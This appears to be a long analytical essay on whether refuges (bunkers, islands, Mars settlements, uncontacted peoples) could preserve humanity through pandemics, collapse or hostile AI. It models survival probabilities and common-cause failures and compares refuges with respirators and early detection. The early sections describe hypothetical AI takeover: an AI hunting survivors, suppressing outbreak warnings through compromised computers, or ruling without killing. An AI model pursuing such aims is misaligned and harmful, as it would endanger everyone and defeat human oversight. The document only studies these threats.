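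An AI able to kill everyone might still leave some survivors alone. Turchin and Green suggest that hunting down small groups might take a hostile AI too much effort, which is plausible while it has rivals to fight or little equipment to spare. Hunting them would become easier as the AI grew stronger. Its motive would depend on the survivors, because the best reason to pursue 100 people in a mine is that their descendants might one day rebuild industry and compete with it, or build another AI. By this reasoning, a refuge designed to restart industry quickly, as Jebari wants, would be a more attractive target than Hanson's hunter-gatherers, and its people could be less likely to survive.

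Turchin and Green also argue that even a one per cent increase in the chance of survival is worth considering, especially because nobody yet has a useful idea of how large some risks, such as unsafe AI, are. The benefit formula gives this some support. Vermeer reports that forecasters often put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10 per cent. Taking the top of that range, a 1 per cent chance that the refuge outlasts the AI and an even chance of recovery, a refuge would raise humanity's chance of survival by

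0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1 in 2,000

This is twice the benefit in the earlier example, which assumed a far better refuge but a far less likely catastrophe. So even if runaway AI is an overkill case, a refuge could still be worthwhile if the risk is large enough. But the 1 per cent is Turchin and Green's illustration, not an estimate. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the benefit would be 1 in 200,000.

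### An AI that releases a pathogen and goes no further

If an AI released a pathogen and did nothing more, a refuge would face the same problem as in any engineered pandemic, and a closed one might protect its occupants. The AI would mainly affect the warning. Governments would rely on computers to detect the outbreak and spread the news, and an AI that had got into those computers could delay both, which would most endanger people in refuges that wait for an alarm before closing.

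One reason the AI might stop is that it broke down. Its computers would need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, so if people still ran the power stations and chip factories, a pandemic that killed the workers would also disable the AI. Vermeer's fourth requirement is missing in this case, which is probably the most favourable one for a refuge. The residents would have to keep out the disease and live without suppliers for as long as it lasted outside, but nobody would come looking for them.

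A competent AI that wanted to survive would foresee this problem and wait until robots could do the work. The favourable case therefore requires an AI that miscalculated, did not care about its own survival, or was following the instructions of a person who wanted only the pandemic. None of these is far-fetched. Human attackers make fatal mistakes, and an AI that could help release a pathogen need not be good at running a power grid. Still, a planner should not assume that an AI clever enough to make the second step necessary would be careless about the first.

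### An AI that takes control without killing

An AI might take control of governments, armies and economies while leaving most people alive. Beckstead leaves the rise of a lasting totalitarian regime out of his analysis, partly because he thinks refuges would have limited use against it, and the same seems true of rule by an AI. A refuge would have to stay free and then help others become free. Independence from networks would help it stay free, because an AI could not watch or manage people through computers they did not have, but it would do little to help a small group overturn a power that had defeated every army.

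Some communities stay independent of a far stronger power because it leaves them alone. Turchin and Green give the example of the Sentinelese of North Sentinel Island, who are hostile to outsiders and could probably survive if everyone else disappeared. India could occupy the island within a day but instead forbids visits. A refuge under an AI's rule might stay independent in the same way for as long as the AI allowed it. Hiding would then matter less than not causing the AI trouble.

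Loss of control might also have no clear beginning. An expert writing in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks humanity could be disempowered and go extinct either quickly, through a rogue AI, or more gradually, as people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. In the gradual case, people who planned to enter a refuge in an emergency would still be at home, because nothing would signal them to leave. As with a stealth pandemic, only a group already living apart would be outside the process. Staying apart while AI made life outside more comfortable would take more conviction than shutting out a plague.

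The same expert calls all other efforts at resilience "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is a good objection to measures that assume most people survive, but it is less persuasive against refuges, which are meant to prevent extinction, unless one also accepts that no refuge could outlast the AI.

### When power, finance and supply fail

An AI could do enormous damage without attacking anyone physically, by disabling the computers that run power grids, banks and ports. To withstand this, a refuge needs to be independent of networks. Distance and secrecy would add little, because software can reach distant computers as easily as nearby ones, and the only people to hide from would be neighbours short of food.

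Remote countries that would do well in a pandemic could do badly in this scenario. New Zealand got through the 2026 oil crisis largely because it could pay for its fuel. If the banking system failed, a tanker might be waiting offshore and nobody could buy its cargo. If the electricity network failed at the same time, the pumps at the fuel terminals would stop. Rationed diesel lasts for months only if someone can get it out of the tanks and knows where to send it. Uncontacted peoples, by contrast, would notice nothing. Survival International, a campaign group that Beckstead cites, estimated that there are more than 100 such groups, and they already know how to live without modern technology.

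For a country, the sensible preparations are ordinary. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about a fictional robot insurgency. Participants prioritised making critical infrastructure more resilient, having a detailed response plan before the crisis, and analysing AI and cyber attacks quickly. An island could add manual controls, paper records of who needs fuel and medicine, and a way to trade without banks.

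A collapse of this kind would kill many people, mostly through hunger and lack of medical care, but it would be unlikely to kill everyone. A refuge's value to humanity would depend on whether the hostile programs stayed on surviving machines. If they did, people who reconnected those machines could set off the failure again, and recovery would require computers that everyone could trust. A refuge could store computers that had never been connected to anything, along with copies of essential software and manuals. This would be cheap compared with housing 100 people underground, and it would not need any residents. However, the hardware would have to come from ordinary factories, and a buyer might be unable to tell whether a chip or program was already compromised when it went into storage.

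### Would Mars be far enough?

The best-known discussion of AI and refuges concerns a settlement on Mars, the most remote refuge anyone has proposed. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes a conversation at Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that people on Mars might preserve human consciousness if there were a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon afterwards invested 5 million dollars in DeepMind to keep an eye on it.

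Other versions of the story include a stronger objection, which is that AI could follow people to Mars. Business Insider, summarising a New York Times article, reported Hassabis as saying that the plan would work only if AI did not make the trip too. In a 2025 interview excerpted by New Savanna (2025), the investor Peter Thiel said Hassabis told Musk that "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars". Thiel was retelling the conversation years later, so the wording is unreliable, but the objection does not depend on who said it.

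Software can easily reach people on Mars. A radio signal from Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, and settlers would want data, software updates and messages from home. Giving up computers would also be hard there, because the settlers' air, water and heat would depend on machinery at every moment. Musk's plans seem to increase the risk. Isaacson describes machines that could work like humans on the surface of Mars as part of the goal of advanced AI, so AI might be building the settlement before many people lived there.

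Physical threats would take much longer to reach Mars. In July 2026 Musk wrote that he had "always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars", according to BASENOR's *Musk on Mars* (2026). BASENOR, a company that sells Tesla accessories, interprets him as meaning that the difficulty of the journey improves the settlers' chances. Flights take about six months, and good launch dates come only every 26 months. This is a very strong barrier to a pathogen, since the crew would fall ill on the way or the settlers could refuse to let them land. An AI that wanted to destroy the settlement would be delayed by at most about 32 months if it had to wait for the next launch date, which would matter little if it had billions of years to spare.

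Nobody can test any of this soon, because the settlement does not exist. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026), Musk said in February 2026 that SpaceX was concentrating on a city on the Moon, which it might build in less than ten years, whereas Mars would take "20+ years". The Moon is a worse hiding place because flights there take about two days and can launch every ten days. A settlement on either would be a refuge only once it could survive without supplies from Earth. When Isaacson met Musk in 2023, Musk was already wondering how much time was left to build such a colony before an AI catastrophe on Earth.

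## How closely is refuge failure tied to the catastrophe itself?

The benefit formula depends on a refuge's chance of surviving the pandemics that kill everyone outside, and those pandemics probably spread in ways isolation cannot stop. Building several refuges does not remove this problem, because whatever gets into one may get into all of them.

### One refuge and two kinds of pandemic

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 severe pandemics break out. In 900 of them, people fall ill soon after infection, so a refuge usually closes in time. Isolation works in 90 per cent of these ordinary pandemics, and 1 per cent of them kill everyone outside. The other 100 are stealth pandemics. Isolation works in only 5 per cent of these, and half of them kill everyone outside.

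| | Ordinary | Stealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Refuge survives | 810 | 5 | 815 |
| Everyone outside dies | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Everyone outside dies and refuge survives | 8.1 | 2.5 | 10.6 |

The refuge survives about 82 per cent of all the pandemics, but only about 18 per cent (10.6 of 59) of those that kill everyone outside, which are the cases in which humanity needs it. Stealth pandemics are a tenth of the total but 85 per cent of those cases.

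The calculation is a weighted average:

P(refuge survives, given that everyone outside dies) = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

Here *s* is the refuge's chance of surviving each kind of pandemic. The weight *w* is the share of pandemics of that kind multiplied by the chance that one of them kills everyone outside, which is 0.009 for ordinary pandemics and 0.05 for stealth ones. The formula assumes that, within each kind, the refuge's survival does not depend on whether the people outside die.

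The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The last column gives the number of pandemics, out of 1,000, in which the only survivors are in the refuge.

| Assumption changed | Survives, all pandemics | Survives when everyone outside dies | Only survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 per cent | 18 per cent | 10.6 |
| Stealth pandemics are 1 per cent of the total, not 10 | 89 per cent | 61 per cent | 9.2 |
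| Stealth pandemics kill everyone outside 10 per cent of the time, not 50 | 82 per cent | 45 per cent | 8.6 |
| Ordinary pandemics kill everyone outside 0.1 per cent of the time, not 1 | 82 per cent | 7 per cent | 3.3 |
| Isolation works 99 per cent of the time against ordinary pandemics, not 90 | 90 per cent | 19 per cent | 11.4 |
| Isolation works 30 per cent of the time against stealth pandemics, not 5 | 84 per cent | 39 per cent | 23.1 |

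The refuge's average survival rate hardly changes in most rows, so it is almost no guide to how often the refuge survives when everyone outside dies. The two rates differ only because deadliness and stealth are linked. If both kinds of pandemic had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone outside, the refuge would survive 82 per cent of those cases too.

The last column, which shows how often the refuge saves humanity, is a better measure of its value than the third, which shows its chance of success in the worst cases. When stealth pandemics are rare, that chance rises to 61 per cent, but there are so few worst cases that the refuge saves humanity slightly less often. Judged by the last column, an extra percentage point of success against stealth pandemics is worth more than five times as much as one against ordinary pandemics, though most of the practical experience from COVID-19 concerns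 ordinary ones.

### Why threats that kill everyone tend to get past isolation

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and resilience, which includes refuges. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances that a threat gets through each layer, given that it got through the earlier ones. A refuge therefore faces only the few threats that nobody managed to prevent or contain, and these are not typical.

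Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also describe three ways a threat could reach everybody without extraordinary bad luck. It could be present everywhere that people might live, like a poison spread through the atmosphere. People could carry it with them, as they carry a disease. Or someone could deliberately track down the survivors. A threat could also enter a refuge in each of these ways, but some are more likely to succeed than others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that a disease carried by people may miss isolated, self-sufficient communities, and that shelters are a possibly attractive defence against it. They are less hopeful about defences against a deliberate pursuer, who can anticipate how people plan to survive.

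*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI that wrecked the world's institutions. The AI would need some additional mechanism to eliminate the survivors, and a refuge would have to withstand that mechanism rather than the collapse.

The people outside the refuge include some who are already isolated, such as submarine crews and uncontacted peoples. If they have all died, isolation has failed everywhere else, which is evidence that it will fail in the refuge too. The example above therefore looks too optimistic. If isolation worked 90 per cent of the time against ordinary pandemics, some isolated group would nearly always survive one, and far fewer than 1 per cent of these pandemics would kill everyone outside. If 0.1 per cent did, the refuge's chance of surviving would be 7 per cent, and if none did, it would be 5 per cent. The evidence is not conclusive,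 since a refuge may have filters or food stores that the others lacked.

There is also a case for a higher figure. An ordinary pandemic might kill most people, and famine or war might then kill the rest. Isolation would then work as well as it usually does, and the refuge would fail only if it ran out of food or someone attacked it. Beckstead leaves such combinations out of his analysis because he considers them very improbable if the catastrophes are largely independent. But one disaster can make the next more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Flights had been diverted to that airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

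The refuge could also matter if some people outside survived but could not recover. Such a pandemic might not have reached every isolated place, so it is weaker evidence that isolation fails. If 5 per cent of ordinary pandemics left the outside world either dead or unable to recover, and the rest of the example stayed the same, the refuge would survive about 45 per cent of the pandemics in which humanity needed it. That figure depends heavily on how easily scattered survivors could rebuild, which nobody knows.

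### Ten refuges that fail together

Adding refuges gives less protection if several can fail for one shared reason, which is known as a common-cause failure. If each of ten refuges has a 50 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, all ten fail in only about one catastrophe in 1,000. Common-cause failures can make the true figure much higher.

Suppose that a share *b* of each refuge's chance of failing, *f*, comes from causes that would make every refuge fail at once. The chance that all *n* refuges fail is then roughly

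P(all fail) = *bf* + ((1 − *b*)*f*)ⁿ

The term *bf* is the chance of a shared failure, and the other term is the chance that all the refuges fail separately. If each of ten refuges has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and a fifth of that chance is shared, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 + 0.4¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. That is about 100 times the chance for independent refuges. The table gives the chance that all the refuges fail when *f* is 50 per cent. The formula is approximate, but the entries should be within two percentage points of the true values.

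| Number of refuges | Nothing shared | 5 per cent shared | 20 per cent shared | 50 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 3 | 13 per cent | 13 per cent | 16 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.5 per cent | 10 per cent | 25 per cent |

If a fifth of each refuge's chance of failure comes from causes shared by all refuges, going from one refuge to three greatly reduces the chance that they all fail, but going from ten to 100 barely changes it. Halving the shared part would help far more than adding those 90 refuges.

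*Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on reliability, applies engineers' beta factor model to ten machine parts that each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 100 billion billion. If 1 per cent of each part's failure chance comes from a cause that affects all ten, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000.

Nobody has measured how much of their failure risk refuges share, and the closest records come from nuclear power. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, reports 341 common-cause failures at American plants between 1989 and 2021. Only about 10 per cent involved similar equipment in different reactor units, so even modest separation seems to make shared failures less likely. This is encouraging for refuges with separate owners and staff. But most of those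 failures came from everyday faults, and no single hazard tested every reactor in the country at once, as a global pandemic would test every refuge.

Refuges all face the same kind of pandemic, which links their failures. Suppose the earlier example had ten refuges that failed independently once the kind of pandemic was fixed. If an ordinary pandemic killed everyone outside, at least one refuge would almost certainly survive. If a stealth pandemic did, all ten would fail about 60 per cent of the time. Overall, at least one refuge would survive in 49 per cent of the pandemics that killed everyone outside. Someone who used the average failure rate of about 18 per cent and assumed complete independence would expect all ten to fail about once in 20 million times.

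Even 49 per cent could be too high, because it is calculated as if each refuge had a separate 5 per cent chance of success against a stealth pandemic. The 5 per cent could instead mean that isolation works at every refuge in 5 per cent of stealth pandemics and at none in the rest. If the success rate against ordinary pandemics also worked this way, ten refuges would do no better than one, and the figure would still be 18 per cent. Estimates of a refuge's reliability rarely make clear which meaning is intended.

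### What refuges share, and which differences help

The most important shared cause of failure is probably infection before the refuges close. In *Biodefense Shelters*, Vaniver points out that if ships reach Pitcairn about once a year, a pandemic that goes unnoticed for six months has about an even chance of missing the island. Pitcairn may get more ships than that, but the reasoning applies to any place with one visit a year. If ten such islands had visits at random times, all ten would receive a ship in those six months in only about 1 in 1,000 cases.

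Planned differences between refuges work better than random ones. If two islands' yearly ships came six months apart, a pandemic that stayed hidden for less than six months could reach only one of them. With 12 islands and a ship to a different one each month, at least one island would have no visitors during any hidden period shorter than 11 months. Staggering the visits costs almost nothing, but it fails if one ship calls at several islands on the same voyage. No timetable would help against a disease that stayed hidden for eight years, as HIV can.

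Shelters that fill up after an alarm all take in people at the same time, so a hundred of them could fail within the same week. Turchin and Green mention private refuges that wealthy people have reportedly built on New Zealand's South Island, and warn that an owner who flies in with family could bring the disease.

Loss of trade is another shared cause of failure, since it would hit every importing country at about the same time. Having some refuges that import nothing would help. These would probably be poorer, smaller and less able to restart industry, which is a reason to have refuges that trade as well.

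Shared equipment is harder to spot. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, where seals failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven emergency pumps. Engineers use different kinds of pump so that one fault cannot stop both, but these had similar seals. The handbook also warns that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. Sealed shelters from two companies might use the same gasket, fan controller or mistaken calculation.

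Refuges can also share a weakness in their staff. *Common Cause Failures* lists poor training, low pay, fear and concern for families among the causes that can affect a whole workforce. Concern for families would affect every refuge with hired staff, because its guards and technicians would have relatives outside asking to come in. Using crews who already live in the refuge with their families would remove much of this problem.

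An attacker with one good search method could also defeat many refuges. It would be harder to find them all if they were built by different groups that did not know about one another, but those groups could not share supplies or coordinate their ships.

Placing refuges far apart protects them less against disease than against localised disasters. Turchin and Green suggest pairing the French Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean with Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic, on the opposite side of the Earth, so that a localised disaster would affect one less than the other. They think Kerguelen, which has no airport, about 45 residents at a scientific station and some 3,000 sheep, suits long survival after a pandemic and social collapse, while Devon Island suits a short, intense disaster. The distance between the islands helps against radioactive fallout or a sudden change in climate,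 but whether a disease carried by people reaches them depends on who visits, and they would fail together if both had infected visitors.

A better pair of refuges for self-spreading threats would fail for different reasons. An island community that lives by fishing and farming would not depend on filters or stored supplies, but seabirds could infect it. A sealed shelter would keep the birds out, but it could fail if it lost power or ran out of supplies. Few threats would defeat both, although mirror bacteria or a determined pursuer might. Turchin and Green also recommend putting a bunker on an island, which adds protection to one refuge but does not create a second, because the same ship would supply the bunker and the island.

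The philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity could survive indefinitely if it lived on a growing number of planets and disasters struck each one independently. But many risks are not independent. According to a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Ord thinks that disease, war and tyranny are "correlated across different planets", so a planet is somewhat more likely to suffer them if another one does. He thinks a small group of risks, including unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's), would almost certainly affect every planet if they affected one.

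This argument weakens the case for settling space but does not defeat it. In the table above, with a fifth of the failure chance shared, ten refuges still cut the chance of total failure from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Distance can also reduce the shared risk. *Space settlement and the time of perils* observes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other, and suggests that the same could be true of settlements in space. Distance does less to keep out information, because harmful ideologies could reach a distant settlement by radio as easily as hostile software could.

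### How narrow is the window?

Beckstead's overkill and underkill catastrophes are extreme cases of the same calculation. In an overkill catastrophe, the refuge has almost no chance of surviving, and in an underkill catastrophe, there is almost no chance that anyone needs it. Beckstead finds that very few catastrophes fall between the two, leaving survivors only in refuges.

Few catastrophes would kill everyone outside a refuge but spare the people inside, partly because a pathogen that is better at reaching isolated people is also better at reaching the refuge. One that spreads less widely leaves survivors elsewhere, and only a narrow range of pathogens would reach every fishing village and uncontacted group but not the refuge. Beckstead sees more promise in food crises and social collapse, where a refuge would help by keeping people, food and skills together in one coordinated group. He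 expects more than 1 in 10,000 people to survive a collapse elsewhere, so the refuge would not have to withstand something that had killed everyone else.

Turchin has guessed that islands could make the difference between survival and extinction in probably less than 1 per cent of possible catastrophes. This estimate includes dangers that no refuge could survive, such as runaway physics experiments, and it doesn't weight kinds of catastrophe by how likely they are. The share of the actual risk that islands address could be well above 1 per cent if an engineered pandemic is much more likely than the exotic dangers, or well below it if rogue AI makes up most of the risk.

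Turchin and Green dispute Beckstead's view that the window is too small to matter. They argue that because catastrophes quickly become rarer as severity increases, one bad enough to kill everyone outside will usually be only just bad enough, and a refuge with some extra protection could survive it. The refuge's chance of survival depends on how quickly severe catastrophes become rare. For a refuge that can withstand catastrophes twice as severe as the people outside can, if each doubling of severity makes catastrophes ten times rarer, the refuge survives 90 per cent of those that kill everyone else. If they become rarer only as slowly as wars do in Hanson's estimate, it survives about 25 per cent.

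The argument suits asteroids and volcanic dust better than pathogens. A larger asteroid does more of the same damage, but pathogens can differ in how they spread. Larger stores or a more remote site may do nothing to stop a pathogen that spreads through birds rather than by coughing. Someone designing a pathogen to kill everyone would also be unlikely to make it only just capable of doing so.

### Why a small window could still matter

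A refuge also has to be ready before the catastrophe. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives the example of a space settlement and a catastrophe that has a 1 per cent chance of happening within 100 years. The settlement takes 30 years to become independent of Earth and then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. It cuts the risk by 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.90 if it were ready at once.

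A bunker on Earth might be ready in five years. If it then had the 18 per cent chance from the pandemic example, it would cut the same risk by about 0.17 percentage points. If its residents had an even chance of rebuilding, humanity's chance of surviving the century would rise by about 1 in 1,200.

Supporters of refuges reply that this is a lot if extinction is bad enough. If humanity would have a trillion more descendants by surviving, which is about 8,000 years of births at today's rate, then raising its chance of survival by 1 in 1,200 is worth more than 800 million future lives on average. At Jebari's price of 2 billion to 20 billion dollars, excluding running costs, that is about 2 to 23 dollars per life. If the refuge's chance of success were 1 per cent instead of 18, the cost would still be very low, at roughly 40 to 400 dollars per life.

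Even for people who give full weight to future generations, the reply is weaker than it seems, because the same trillion descendants would make nearly any measure that lowered the risk of extinction look worth its cost. Choosing between those measures requires realistic estimates of how much each one lowers the risk. Using the refuge's 82 per cent average instead of its 18 per cent chance in the worst cases would make it look more than four times as effective as it is.

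## What would new refuges add to existing ones and to other defences?

A new refuge would save humanity only if the places that are already isolated had failed too. Its value therefore depends on what those places lack and on what else the same money could buy.

### People who are already isolated

Uncontacted peoples are probably the best existing hedge against a disease that travels with people. They live without imports, raise children, and need no warning because they are always isolated. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries. The organisation's older estimate was over 100, and the increase is partly due to better documentation.

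Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, reports that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups and mining more than 40 per cent, and that almost half could be wiped out within ten years. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world’s 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples said he had too little information to endorse the ten-year forecast, though he thought the world was at a tipping point.

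In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people, according to Survival International. Poor health can persist afterwards, as Mongabay's *Drought and state neglect deepen health crisis for Peru’s recently contacted Matsés* (2026) describes. The Mashco Piro of Peru, thought to be the largest uncontacted group, number only about 750, according to Heath's *Peruvian government blocks proposal to protect uncontacted Indigenous people’s territory* (2026), so an 80 per cent loss would leave about 150. Heath also reports that the Peruvian government has blocked a proposal to protect their territory.

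Isolated groups do not always stay isolated. On 16 November 2026, about 20 Awá people living in isolation in north-eastern Brazil approached a village of another people, the Guajajara, according to Mongabay's *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous Awá people in Brazil exposes vulnerability* (2026). During a pandemic, visitors like these could carry the disease back to their group. A severe drought or a disease of forest animals might also harm most isolated groups at once, because 95 per cent of them live in the Amazon.

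Nobody could train or equip these peoples as a refuge without the contact that endangers them. Protecting their land would help them now and would also preserve the hedge. Other isolated groups have different gaps:

| Who is already isolated | Rough numbers | What they lack as a refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted peoples | At least 196 groups, the largest of about 750 people | Immunity to common diseases, secure land, industrial knowledge |
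| Submarine crews | 59 American nuclear submarines in 2014, each with over 100 people | Enough women, children, food for more than a few months |
| Antarctic stations in winter | At least 1,000 people at 38 stations in 2020 | Children, any way to grow enough food |
| Pitcairn islanders | About 31 people | Enough people |
| Bunkers | Space for millions, mostly in Switzerland and Finland | Residents before an alarm, food for more than about a year |

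Because submarines leave port at different times, some would probably be at sea when a new disease reached their home port. But a patrol lasts only about three months, so a disease that stayed hidden for longer could infect every crew.

Bunkers for leaders were not designed to restart a population. Beckstead notes that Mount Weather, an American government bunker, was originally all-male. Commercial shelters are better suited to this, though their customers would still arrive only after an alarm. Vivos, an American company, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by November 2012, and its shelters were to hold a year's food and a vault of frozen sperm and eggs.

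None of these groups combines permanent residents of both sexes with years of food and modern technical knowledge. A new refuge could, and Jebari's underground design comes closest. The value of this combination depends on how many people and which skills recovery would require.

### How many survivors are enough?

A species' minimum viable population is the smallest population likely to last. *Biological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts* quotes a standard definition by Shaffer, which requires a 99 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years despite bad luck and natural catastrophes.

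Inbreeding is one danger for a small population. Geneticists measure it with the effective population size, *N*ₑ, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. *N*ₑ is usually smaller than the head count, because some people have no children and others have many. A population loses a fraction 1/(2*N*ₑ) of its genetic variety each generation.

| Effective size | Lost per generation | Left after ten generations |
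|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 50 | 1 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 100 | 0.5 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 500 | 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent |

A rule of thumb in conservation is that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 in the short term, to prevent rapid inbreeding, and at least 500 in the long term, so that it can still adapt to new conditions. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* explains both thresholds, and *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* reports that some researchers would double them.

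The head count has to be larger still. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an estimate that effective size averages about a tenth of the minimum viable head count across 102 species, and another that the minimum viable population averaged about 7,300 adults across 102 vertebrate populations. At a ratio of one tenth, a refuge of 100 people might have an effective size of only 10. People can do better than wild animals by avoiding marriage between close relatives and ensuring that nearly everyone has children. Fast growth would also limit the genetic damage. At 1 per cent a year, 100 people would become 1,000 in about 230 years, or roughly nine generations.

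The figure of 100 survivors that Hanson assumed rests partly on *On the Number of New World Founders* (Hey, 2005), which estimated that the founders of the Americas had an effective size of fewer than 80. Matheny treated this as a head count when he wrote that fewer than 100 founders had populated the Americas, but the actual number was probably larger. Other estimates of the effective size are higher. *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?* estimates roughly 230 to 300, with a plausible range of about 100 to 3,700, and *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* estimates 1,000 to 5,400. The founders of the Americas are also a biased sample, because small groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study.

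Chance can ruin a small group even if its members are genetically healthy. According to *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a settlement of 1,000 people needs about 13 births a year to stay the same size. A refuge of 100 would have about 13 in a decade, and there is a one in four chance that at least nine of those children would be the same sex. A small loss can also have a larger effect years later. In the paper's example, a shock that shrinks the total population by only 1.7 per cent cuts the number of people turning 20 by a quarter two decades afterwards.

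Much of the disagreement about how many people an isolated population needs is about surviving catastrophes. *World ships* (2020), a study of spacecraft that would carry people for many generations, contrasts two researchers' views. Moore favours smaller populations because small human groups have generally survived disasters well by moving to new land. Smith wants far more people because a closed population has nowhere to go. Refuge residents would also have nowhere to go while the doors were shut, though their situation would be closer to the one Moore describes once they could leave. A refuge that has to stay closed for generations therefore needs many more people than one that can open after a few years.

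A refuge also needs enough people to do the work of staying alive. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculated how many people could survive on Mars without supplies from Earth. Larger groups need fewer hours of work per person because they can share buildings, water systems and workshops. Salotti roughly estimates that the hours needed fall below the hours available at 110 people. The estimate assumes that people spend about 31 per cent of their time working on average, or some 52 hours a week, including cooking and child care. It leaves out the risk that the only person who understands a machine dies.

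Smaller population figures are usually for easier goals. In a simulation described in *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*, 22 settlers were enough to keep a Mars colony at ten or more people for 28 years.

On this evidence, a few hundred healthy people living together on good land would have a reasonable chance of recovering, and 100 is closer to a bare minimum than a safe target. Hanson thinks recovery might take many thousands of survivors if they were scattered across the world and could not reach one another.

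He also suggests storing sperm, which might in principle reduce the number of people needed to one fertile woman. He says that cutting the requirement from 1,000 people to ten would help as much as making such disasters 50 times rarer. His own formula gives about seven times, which is still a large gain and would take only a small freezer, provided that someone could keep it cold.

### Farmers or engineers?

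Hanson's plan to stock a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers gives survival a much higher priority than fast recovery. He suggests rotating residents through a protected region where they could practise simple living, and isolating people to test whether they could return to that way of life.

Beckstead objects that such skills would not be scarce. Uncontacted peoples already have them, and if even a small fraction of everyone else survived, it would include farmers and hunters. Technical culture might be harder to replace. Beckstead suggests that industrial society might never recur, drawing on the historian Joel Mokyr's argument that it might not have arisen anywhere if it had not arisen in Europe. If Mokyr is right, a world repopulated only by hunter-gatherers might never industrialise again; otherwise it probably would eventually, and preserving technical skill would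 mainly save time.

Farming knowledge may be the best compromise. Hanson says the farming population doubled only about every thousand years because growth depended on domesticating new plants and animals. At that rate, 100 people would take about 13,000 years to become a million. Survivors with today's seeds and livestock would not have to domesticate anything, and at 1 per cent growth a year they would reach a million in about 930 years. Books copied a few times could last that long. Hanson is right that 100 people could not run factories, but their descendants might be able to, and a library takes up little room. The first residents would need to be good farmers who could also read, teach and keep records.

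### Respirators and early detection

Other defences protect far more people for the money. Biosecurity researchers have proposed stockpiling 30 million reusable respirators in the United States for less than 500 million dollars. They would go to workers who keep power, water, food and hospitals running while others stay at home. Each respirator would block at least 99 per cent of particles. If it also filtered exhaled air, the number of particles passing between two wearers would fall about 10,000-fold.

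| Measure | Estimated cost | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators for critical workers | Under 500 million dollars | 30 million workers |
| Early detection, cheap version | Under 100 million dollars a year | Everyone, if governments act on the warning |
| Early detection across the United States | 18.4 billion dollars, then 10.4 billion a year | Everyone, if governments act on the warning |
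| Jebari's underground refuge | 2 to 20 billion dollars, plus running costs | 150 residents |

The respirator price holds only if buying in bulk brings the cost below 17 dollars a mask. At 50 dollars a mask, near the price of some current models, the stockpile would cost 1.5 billion dollars, still less than the cheapest version of Jebari's refuge.

The cost of detection is much less certain. The cheap proposal aims to recognise any new pathogen by the time 0.1 per cent of people have caught it. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* estimates the cost of a national network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for genetic material, and that yearly cost is about 100 times higher. If only the expensive version works, detection would cost more than several refuges.

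These measures would also help in milder pandemics, which are far more likely and in which a refuge of 150 people would contribute almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. By that estimate, reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, even if no pandemic ever threatened humanity's survival.

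This supports Beckstead's conjecture, which he did not argue in detail, that conventional biosecurity would do more than refuges to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. He also ranked two other measures above refuges: building up the general stock of skills, capital and food that survivors would need, and testing ways to expand food production quickly in a crisis.

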